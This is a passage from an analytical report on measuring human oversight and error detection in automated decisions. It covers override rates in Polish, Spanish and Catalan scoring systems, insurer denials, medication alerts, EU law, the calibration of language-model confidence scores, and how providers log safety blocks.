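| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | Points for 24 items | 99.4% | Ministry letter, 2015 |
| VioGén, domestic violence, Spain | Weighted sum of 35 indicators | About 95% | Study from 2014, and officials in 2024 |
| RisCanvi, prisons, Catalonia | Statistical model with 10 or 43 items | "95%, if not more" | An official's estimate in an interview |

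All three are scoring rules that people designed, not machine-learning models. They are still relevant to AI features because the official also receives a finished result and must decide whether to follow it. But a score has no text that a careful reader could check for mistakes, so these rates can't be compared directly with those for drafted replies.

### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The sorting used 24 items, each worth between 0 and 8 points according to GISWatch. Eight of the items, such as age and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. Job centres put about a third of people in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes.

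*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites the ministry's figure that counsellors changed 0.58% of all profiles. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. The two figures are compatible, since a counsellor who profiled each person in an average caseload of 234 once would have changed one or two profiles at that rate.

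A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and a message in the software warned that the system registered every change. Counsellors had little time for extra writing, since the average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

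Overrides were rare even though many job centres were dissatisfied with the system. In a government evaluation, 44% called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Counsellors could also influence the result through the answers they entered, so the low override rate doesn't show that the software decided alone. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if she thought it was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

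*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), by the same two researchers, describes such practices as working around the system without overtly correcting it. Staff who use an AI feature can do something similar. If a support agent rewords a request three times before getting a draft they are willing to send, a log that counts only final decisions will show one approval.

The override rate also doesn't measure how many profiles were wrong. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018 on the more formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have defined which data the system used.

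The UK Home Office's IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) tool, which recommends what to do next in immigration cases, has a similar imbalance between accepting and rejecting. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International and reported by the Guardian in 2024, officials had to give a written explanation to reject a recommendation about returning someone to their country of origin, but could accept one with a single click and no explanation. The Home Office described the tool as rules-based and said that officials review every recommendation. The form's design is a reason to expect few rejections, but the documents don't show how often officials reject recommendations. Asking for a reason either way, as in the *Think Before You Accept* experiment, would remove the imbalance.

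### Police scores in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in 35 indicators, and the software assigns a risk level. The level determines her protection, from occasional follow-up calls to round-the-clock surveillance.

The many reports of a 95% acceptance rate may all rest on one measurement. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the auditing organisation Eticas, took the figure from a 2014 publication, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes it to a 2014 study. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes it to officials, who may have had newer data or repeated the old figure. The ministry has revised the questionnaire since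 2014.

According to Eticas, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, so the record shows disagreement only where officers thought a score was too low. Suppose officers considered 5% of the scores too low and 10% too high. They would raise the 5% and have to leave the 10% unchanged. The acceptance rate would be 95%, although officers agreed with only 85% of the scores.

VioGén's records, unlike the Polish ones, can be compared with what happened later. According to Interior Ministry figures in the New York Times, about 8% of women with a negligible risk score and 14% of those with a low one reported further harm. The newspaper also examined judicial reports on 98 women killed after an assessment and found that 55 had a negligible or low score.

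Most women in the system have such scores, so this 56% shouldn't be read as VioGén's error rate. If 85% of the assessed women had them, a woman with a higher score was more than four times as likely to be killed as one with a lower score, even though police gave her more protection. The score therefore seems to give some indication of the danger. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. The figures don't show how often an officer should have raised a score. To find that out, someone would have to review the scores that officers left unchanged and establish what the officers could have known at the time.

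The case of Lobna Hemid suggests how hard it can be for police to spot a wrong risk score. In January 2022 she reported her husband, VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the score. Seven weeks later he killed her. A police report noted that she had been tired during questioning and wanted to go home, and neighbours told a newspaper that police had not interviewed them. An officer who checked the score against the completed questionnaire might have found nothing wrong, because the score left out anything the questionnaire had missed.

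A second official may rely on the same score. In 2016, VioGén gave Stefany González Escarraman a negligible risk score, and a judge cited that score when denying her a restraining order. Her husband killed her about a month later. Her file contained decisions by both the police and a judge, but the judge's decision was not an independent check of the score.

VioGén 2 has been in use since October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025), and new operating rules took effect on 1 July 2025. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the new version can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and that police must enter more information. The 95% figure from the old version is therefore weak evidence about the new one. For example, officers who used to raise a "no risk" rating by one step no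 longer need to, so the override rate could fall without any change in how carefully they review.

### Prison scores in Catalonia

Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff interview inmates every six months and enter the risk factors. The software then rates the risk as low, medium or high, and about a hundred "validators" check the result. The ratings inform decisions about parole and temporary leave. The prison administration considered machine learning but decided the benefit would not justify the cost.

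Jordi Camps, an official in the justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the software's result matched the validators' in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). As with an approved draft, a match doesn't show whether the validator studied the file.

An official report from 2014 allows a rough comparison with outcomes. RisCanvi had given a medium or high rating to 77% of the inmates who later reoffended, and a low rating to 57% of those who did not. An outside researcher noted that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 11% of the inmates reoffended. Of 1,000 inmates, 467 would have had a medium or high rating, and 84 of them would have reoffended. The other 533 would have had a low rating, and 25 of them would have reoffended. Judged by outcome, 408 of the 1,000 ratings would have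 been wrong (383 medium or high and 25 low). Validators who changed 50 ratings could have corrected at most an eighth of those errors.

This is not strong evidence of rubber-stamping, because a medium rating is not a prediction that someone will reoffend. About 18% of the inmates rated medium or high reoffended, compared with 5% of those rated low, so the ratings were informative even though most people with a higher rating did not reoffend. Validators can't see the future either, so an outcome can contradict a score even when they missed no mistake they could have caught. The same applies to any AI feature that estimates a risk, and it makes ground truth harder to define than it is for a refund date.

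A validator who overrode the software more often would not necessarily make better decisions, and agreeing with it may even be the better choice. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), people predicted whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years. Their predictions were systematically more accurate when they had support from a machine-learning version of a justice department's tool. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the Catalan tool, says it is about as accurate as human experts and more lenient.

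The match rate can still hide serious gaps. Euronews (2024) reports that the audit firm Dribia found no serious discriminatory bias in RisCanvi, but that the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. An overall match rate of 95% does not show this failure. The rate also leaves out prisoners without a current rating, since validators have nothing to accept or reject. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

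### Denials that nobody appealed

An appeal lets the person affected point out an error that the reviewer missed. Like counts of customer complaints, counts of appeals can mislead, as US health insurance shows. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans within Medicare, the public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and they often require approval before a treatment. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed slightly under 12% of denials in both 2023 and 2024, and that insurers fully or partly overturned slightly over 80% of the denials they reconsidered. These counts cover all denials, whether or not software played a part.

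Appealed denials are not a random sample, because people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a helpful doctor or an expensive treatment at stake. Others may give up because they are ill, don't know that they can appeal, or pay for the treatment themselves. An insurer's appeal records therefore don't establish that the 88% of denials nobody disputed were right, or that 80% of all denials were wrong.

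Suppose there were 1,000 denials, 115 appeals and 93 successful ones. If all the denials that nobody appealed were correct, 9% of all denials were wrong. If all the unappealed denials were incorrect, 98% were wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow this range, for the same reason that selective labels leave an error rate uncertain. Even the 9% figure assumes that a successful appeal proves an error, but some appeals succeed because the doctor supplies a document missing from the original request. In those cases, the first decision may have been correct on the evidence available.

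A doctor's signature on a denial is weak evidence that the doctor reviewed the claim, too. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to check whether the test or procedure on each claim was one it accepted for the diagnosis. Company doctors could sign off denials of the mismatched claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

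Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, that the review happens after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care, and that the software is a simple code-matching tool, not AI. If the only question is whether two codes match, a doctor may have little to read, but then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing to the software's result.

Reviewing 300,000 denials takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states the general condition that the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. Otherwise, some cases go unreviewed or all get less attention. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotion left them less time per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Operators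 who count sign-offs should therefore also find out how many hours reviewers had for them.

### Medication alerts

When override rates are low, readers may suspect that people don't check. Override rates for medication alerts are high, which can lead to the opposite mistake. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor can follow the warning or override it. Many of these alerts come from fixed rules, not machine learning.

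Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53%. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged about half appropriate. In a later study of hospital inpatients by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 73% of alerts, and the researchers judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate.

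The average does not show the large differences between kinds of alert. In the 2014 study, clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts about equally often.

| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of those overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Most of the ignored allergy alerts were probably a nuisance, for instance because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, but most of the ignored kidney alerts deserved attention. An operator who saw only the override rates would treat both kinds of alert alike, even though the allergy problem calls for fewer alerts and the kidney problem calls for better alerts or more time to act on them.

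A high rejection rate can come from irrelevant alerts, good judgement or habit, and these can occur together. A clinician who correctly dismisses nine useless warnings may dismiss the tenth before reading it. That override may still happen to be appropriate, so an expert's agreement with it doesn't prove that the clinician considered the warning.

### What European law asks of reviewers

European law uses human involvement as a safeguard, so whether officials really review a result also has legal consequences. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require the reviewer's involvement to be meaningful rather than a token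 gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* proposed tools to help organisations work out when intervention meets this standard.

Article 22 of the GDPR leaves a gap where a person formally makes the decision. Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that the article had "a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, whose results inform officials but don't bind them. Eticas saw a similar gap in a Spanish law that provides for audits of fully automated administrative actions. It argued that a system whose scores police accept 95% of the time should also need an independent audit.

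In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. How often officials depart from a score is relevant evidence of how strongly they draw on it. But officials may also agree with a score for good reasons, and Article 22 of the GDPR sets no minimum override rate.

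Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of automation bias. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, public benefits and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so some scoring tools may fall outside it, though Castillo Ocaranza describes RisCanvi as high-risk under the Act.

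Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies assume that an official can recognise a bad recommendation and correct it, but research has repeatedly found that people defer to wrong advice or override good advice. Green thinks the policies can do harm, because an agency can justify a flawed system by pointing to the human in charge and blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency adopts the system.

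Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, notes that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and paid too little attention to their working conditions. She identifies policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology as four sets of factors that shape oversight. Polish counsellors were critical of the profiling tool, so misplaced trust alone doesn't explain their reluctance to override it. They had only a few minutes per person, every change required extra paperwork, and the ministry could see each change. An agency can change all three conditions. But better conditions might not help with errors that are invisible in the file, and radiologists in experiments followed wrong suggestions without any such pressure.

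*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously assess how effective human control is, because untested oversight may make things worse for the people affected. Current rules don't consistently require this. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) analysed 37 British and EU policy documents on AI in public services. Both the British and EU documents call for testing and oversight, but they leave important choices about measures and thresholds to the organisations involved. An agency that reports only its override rate could therefore claim to monitor human oversight without measuring how many wrong recommendations its officials catch.

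## What the frequency of low-confidence outputs can show

Approvals, overrides and appeals require someone to act, but software can compute a confidence score for every draft before anyone reads it. A count of low scores may reveal errors, depending on what the score measures and whether its relation to errors stays the same from month to month.

### Where a score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The confidence score that is easiest to compute is the average or lowest probability among the tokens in the answer. It measures how predictable the wording was, which is related to accuracy but isn't the same thing. A reply that could have opened in ten equally good ways may score low even if the refund date it gives is correct.

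A developer can also ask the model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, or ask whether its own answer is true and use the probability it gives to the word "true". The developer can also put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. This works better for numbers than for long replies, which are harder to compare, and eight repeats cost about eight times as much as one answer. A separate verifier can also produce the score, either a second model that checks the first or a small classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Some of these classifiers, called probes, use the model's internal activations, which an operator who rents a model from a provider usually can't obtain.

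Even token probabilities may be unavailable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial providers often restrict access to them, while *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) reports that most providers' interfaces expose the top few at each step. Stated confidence is available from every provider but seems to be a weaker signal. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that, on average across five models, token probabilities and agreement in meaning separated right from wrong answers better than the confidence expressed in the answer's wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most of the scoring methods it tested were insensitive to changes in an answer's meaning, so a draft that lost the word "not" might keep nearly the same score.

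### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, outputs with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if wrong outputs tend to score lower than right ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of wrong outputs that would be flagged and the share of right ones that would be flagged by mistake. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score that discriminates perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that discriminates no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

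Suppose 92% of a feature's drafts are right and every draft gets a score of 92%. The score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all drafts score the same. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this argument to explain why researchers should report both calibration and AUROC.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the opposite case. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Removing those that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's stated chance of success averaged 62%, but it solved only 9 (10%). Although its percentages were far too high, they were useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC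 of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70, so someone with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with those it rated highest. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them closely related.

Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were right. The model's token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. Rescaling lowered the average to 53% but barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.64 to 0.62. Rescaling can't make confidence better at separating right decisions from wrong ones if it keeps the outputs in the same order.

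An operator needs discrimination to choose which drafts a person should check, and calibration to estimate how many drafts are wrong. The operator can interpret a change in the frequency of low-confidence drafts only if the relation between confidence scores and errors stays stable, which neither discrimination nor calibration guarantees.

### The same number of flags, twice the errors

Suppose the support feature writes 10,000 drafts a month and flags the 500 that score below its confidence threshold. Of the flagged drafts, 40% are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. Then the company starts selling goods from outside sellers, who have their own refund terms. The feature quotes the company's usual terms, with high confidence, to customers who bought from those sellers. It still flags 500 drafts a month, and 40% of those are still wrong, but the error rate among the rest has risen from 2%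 to 6%.

In another month, the customers' questions stay the same, but the provider updates the model. The new version is as accurate as the old one, but its confidence scores are lower overall.

| | Before | New kind of question | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged drafts | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Wrong drafts among them | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) | 260 (17%) |
| Unflagged drafts | 9,500 | 9,500 | 8,500 |
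| Wrong drafts among them | 190 (2%) | 570 (6%) | 130 (1.5%) |
| All wrong drafts | 390 | 770 | 390 |
| Low-confidence frequency | 5% | 5% | 15% |

The new questions nearly double the number of errors but don't change the frequency of low-confidence outputs. The share of errors that the threshold catches falls from 51% to 26%, but measuring this drop requires knowing which unflagged drafts were wrong. The update triples the frequency, although the number of errors stays the same. An operator who tracked only the frequency would investigate the update and overlook the new questions.

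*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a real case of the first kind. The researchers trained a model on data from the messaging service Telegram in January and used it unchanged until May. They tracked its average uncertainty, which needs no labels, and set aside the true error rate for comparison.

| Month | Average uncertainty | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
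| January | 0.212 | 13.4% |
| February | 0.232 | 24.0% |
| March | 0.247 | 27.5% |
| April | 0.242 | 30.9% |
| May | 0.242 | 34.6% |

Uncertainty rose with the error rate until March, so the monitor would have given an early warning. Uncertainty then fell slightly and stayed flat while the error rate climbed another seven points. An operator might have concluded in April that the problem had stabilised. On data from Reddit, uncertainty and the error rate moved together more closely.

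Yorke, from the experimental half of the study of public-service AI, is an example of the second kind. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics under eight configurations, which varied details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Accuracy against human coders stayed between 68% and 70%, but the share of outputs with confidence scores below 0.99 ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

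Part of this spread comes from how the software extracted the score. It used the highest probability among the valid topic codes at one position in the text, and when the model reasoned first, that position could come before the final answer. With step-by-step reasoning, nearly every output scored close to 1, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy was 68.7% among the unflagged outputs and 68.5% among all outputs, so excluding the flagged ones made little difference. Under the default configuration, the same threshold flagged 36% of outputs, and accuracy was 83.6% among the rest, compared with 69.6% among all outputs.

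The frequency of low-confidence outputs can also fall because scores have moved to the extremes. In *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026), a classifier passed product reviews that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a language model for a second opinion. Fine-tuning the classifier on a new domain made most of its scores more extreme, so it passed on far fewer reviews. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that a new prompt or answer format can shift token probabilities without any change in capability, and they advise retraining a monitor whenever the configuration changes.

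### How well scores find errors

Some confidence scores discriminate between correct and incorrect outputs. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a tool for detecting AI-written peer reviews, had an average confidence of 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. With a threshold of 0.80, it could classify 79% of reviews automatically at 94.7% accuracy and leave the rest to people. The paper describes these scores as well calibrated, but the gap between the two averages is evidence of discrimination rather than calibration.

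Results vary widely among general-purpose models. ConfidenceBench asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. It scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% every time gives 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than Google's older 2.5 models. Replacing a model with a newer one can therefore make stated confidence less reliable. A quarter of the questions were unknowable by design, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, so these scores don't predict how a model would do on refund questions.

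Errors with high confidence scores matter most for monitoring because nobody looks for them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) gave three small open models about 6,100 questions on company filings, each with a numerical answer. Wang then had the models answer each question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident answers | Confident answers that were wrong | Share of all errors that were confident |
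|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 82% | 23% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 72% | 20% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 36% | 15% | 13% |

The last column follows from Wang's counts. Llama was the least accurate of the three, but seven in eight of its errors came with some visible disagreement. Qwen made fewer errors, but most of them looked certain. An operator who switched from Llama to Qwen would see the low-confidence frequency drop from 64% to 18%. Accuracy would improve by only ten percentage points, and the number of confident errors would more than triple.

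Scores that take less compute didn't solve the problem. Among the confident answers, the best single score from token probabilities or self-assessment had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.63, while probes reached 0.68 to 0.77. A reviewer who checked the lowest-scoring fifth of Qwen's answers would see 45% of all errors using the probe and 37% using self-assessment, compared with 20% in a random fifth. However, in a pilot, a probe trained on a randomly initialised network, which had learned nothing, still reached about 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text. The probes' AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang moved them from one set of financial questions to another. Larger models may behave differently.

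In a test on financial questions reported in *Pinocchio* (2026), the lowest-scoring half of the outputs contained 83% of the errors. Of the 571 outputs the system labelled reliable, 27 were wrong.

Confidence scores often become worse at separating correct outputs from errors when inputs change, which is when a monitor most needs them to work. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that find names, such as those of companies, in financial text. The AUROC for a model that labels text without generating any fell from 0.92 on familiar material to about 0.62 on news and tweets. For a small generative model, it fell less, from 0.80 to about 0.7. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation. Classifiers trained to predict errors from the question learn which kinds of question used to be easy, which doesn't transfer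 to a new mix of questions. Average token probability held up better because it comes from generating the answer.

### The Checking Problem

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) expresses discrimination in terms of workload. The study covers six document workflows from regulated finance, such as extracting the terms of a fund, reconciling balances and summarising filings. Models from four families did each task in three ways. The first version only performed the task, the second also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, and the third did all of this and then checked its output against the source. This gave 72 configurations, each run three times per case. Of these, 57 got everything right in at least one run on one case, as in a successful demonstration. Only 32 met a production standard that required 99% accuracy, identical answers on repetition, genuine citations and an AUROC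 of at least 0.70.

Ahuja marked each claim in summaries of real filings by whether the passage it cited occurred in the filing. Stated confidence barely distinguished the claims that passed from those that failed, with an average AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence was therefore almost no help in finding invented citations, but the test didn't measure whether it could help find false statements. The estimate also rests on few errors, because there were only three filings and about 96% of the claims passed.

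To calculate the review burden, Ahuja used half of the cases to set a confidence threshold meant to leave at most 1% of elements wrong, then applied it to the other half.

| Version | Share of output to review | Error tolerance held |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own output | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The 100% follows from the method, because a reviewer can't sort a tool's outputs by confidence if the tool gives no score. The drop to 49% is more informative, though in three of 20 configurations an operator who relied on the threshold would have let through more errors than intended. Ahuja describes the self-checking version as the only one that exceeded the tolerance, but the difference between three failures and four could easily be chance. That version also took 2.3 times as long as the plain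 one.

No reviewers took part, so the calculation leaves out errors that people miss while checking. Ahuja, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, calls the sample modest. Four of the six workflows used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. One answer key was wrong, and two models lost marks for correct answers until Ahuja noticed. The study gives good reason to measure the review burden before deploying a feature, but its 49% figure isn't a sound basis for planning staffing.

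### Estimating accuracy without labels

If scores are calibrated, an operator can estimate the error rate without checking any drafts. Ten thousand drafts with an average score of 96.1% should contain about 390 errors. This is called confidence-based performance estimation. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative that uses the frequency of low-confidence outputs as the estimate. The operator takes outputs already known to be right or wrong and sets a confidence threshold so that the share scoring below it equals their error rate. The share of new outputs below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate. In tests on image and text classifiers, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

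Both methods can work when the mix of questions changes but the right answer to each question doesn't. Suppose the feature is right on 99% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones, and its confidence scores match these rates. If the share of hard questions rises from 10% to 40%, accuracy falls from 98.1% to 95.4%, and the average score falls too.

Neither method works if the company changes its refund policy and the feature keeps quoting the old one. Customers ask the same questions, and the model writes the same replies with the same scores, but many replies are now wrong. Researchers call this concept drift. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of change, because the same inputs can have different right answers. Any estimate therefore assumes something about what has changed. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) says confidence-based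 estimation assumes calibrated scores and no concept drift. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) adds that the scores must be calibrated on current traffic, which an operator can confirm only with recent verdicts.

Solozobov (2026), also an independent researcher, tested this limit in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, using about 590,000 card transactions, where confirming fraud can take weeks. A combination of label-free indicators detected every artificial change that affected the inputs, but never one that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Solozobov notes that confidence-based estimates tend to be too optimistic under this second kind of change, known as concept drift. Monitoring practice mostly neglects it too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found only two sources that monitored it. A support team at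 least knows when its own policies change and can check a batch of drafts that day.

Estimation for language models is still imprecise. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a small classifier on token probabilities from two science and mathematics benchmarks and used it to estimate accuracy on eight others. Across nine models, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points when one training benchmark was easy and the other very hard, and from 9 to 19 points when both were of medium difficulty. For comparison, the rise from 390 to 770 errors in the support example is less than 4 points. An estimate that is always off by the same amount could still show a change, and most of the estimates closely followed the differences between benchmarks. On real chat conversations, where quality was graded by another AI model, the estimates tracked those grades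 closely for only four of the nine models.

In the same experiments, the estimates for whole benchmarks were sometimes accurate even when the classifier could hardly tell right from wrong on individual answers, because averaging cancelled much of the noise. An operator could therefore use a score that ranks single answers poorly to compare groups of questions, but not to pick which drafts to check.

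### Sending only doubtful drafts to people

Many products use the score to decide which outputs a person sees. The best threshold depends on the costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this. Let q be the probability that an output is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and h the chance that the output is still wrong after review. Accepting the output costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + hL. Review is therefore worthwhile only if:

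q < 1 − h − c/L

If a review takes 3 minutes and leaves 2% of outputs wrong, it is worth doing below 93% confidence when an error wastes an hour, but only below 38% when an error wastes 5 minutes. Using one threshold for every kind of draft would therefore waste time on some and miss errors in others. The rule also needs calibrated scores, because it treats the confidence score q as the probability that the output is correct.

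In practice h depends on q, because a doubtful draft is more likely to still be wrong after review. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors and leave correct drafts alone, the condition becomes q < 1 − c/(dL). Fewer drafts are therefore worth sending to a person when review is careless. For the error that wastes an hour, the threshold falls from 93% if reviewers catch three quarters of errors to 67% if they catch 15%.

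Routing by confidence also limits what the operator can learn. If the reviewers in the support example see only the 500 flagged drafts and catch every error, they correct 200 in the month before the new questions and 200 in the month after. The correction rate stays at 40%, while the wrong replies that reach customers rise from 190 to 570. This is another case of partial verification bias, because the confidence score determines which drafts are reviewed. In the product-review study, too, every correction fell between 0.3 and 0.7 because the second model was given only cases in that range. Those corrections can't show that the classifier was right outside it.

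Reviewers' detection rate on flagged drafts does not apply to unflagged drafts. Errors are much rarer in unflagged drafts, so reviewers would probably miss a larger share of them (the low-prevalence effect).

Huang, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, could count the errors outside the review queue because experts had already labelled all 2,000 cases. Two language models each matched a garbled payment description to a merchant or answered that none of the candidates fitted. The system accepted the 1,633 answers on which both models agreed under the confidence rules and left the other 367 for review. Of the accepted answers, 51 were wrong, and in 46 of these both models had missed a merchant that was on the list. A team that reviewed only the 367 would not have found these errors. Finding them requires checking a random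 sample of accepted answers.

A stricter threshold would have made this worse, because the system treated a low-confidence match as no match. It could therefore report a high-confidence "no match" when both models had found a match with low confidence. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.86 added 40 wrong answers to the accepted set.

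## What safety blocks and provider errors can show

Unlike a confidence score, which is an estimate, a blocked request or failed call is an event logged at an exact time, so both are good for detecting sudden problems. But a block may be a mistake, a retry may succeed before anyone notices the failure, and a successful call may return a worse answer than it would have a week earlier.

### Four kinds of safety block

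Most safety filters are classifiers, small AI models that label text as allowed or forbidden. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer while the model writes it. The model itself may also refuse a request because it was trained to, or the provider may reroute the request to a less capable model.

| Kind of block | What the reviewer gets | Usual log entry |
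|---|---|---|
| Input filter | No draft | An error, or a successful call with the stop reason "refusal" |
| Output filter | Part of a draft, or none | A successful call with a stop reason such as "refusal" or "content_filter" |
| Model refusal | A polite sentence declining to help | A successful call with a normal ending |
| Rerouting | A complete draft from a weaker model | A successful call, at best with the name of the model that answered |

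Web servers send a numeric code with each response. The code 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a fault on the server. Providers report safety blocks with different codes. Microsoft's Azure cloud returns 400 ("Bad Request") when a prompt triggers the input filter. Anthropic returns 200 with the stop reason "refusal", and its *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring built only on error rates won't show these refusals. If a filter blocked 140 of 10,000 requests, those blocks would add 1.4 percentage points to the error rate under Microsoft's convention and nothing under Anthropic's. An operator who switched from Azure's convention to Anthropic's could see errors fall even though just as many customers' questions went unanswered.

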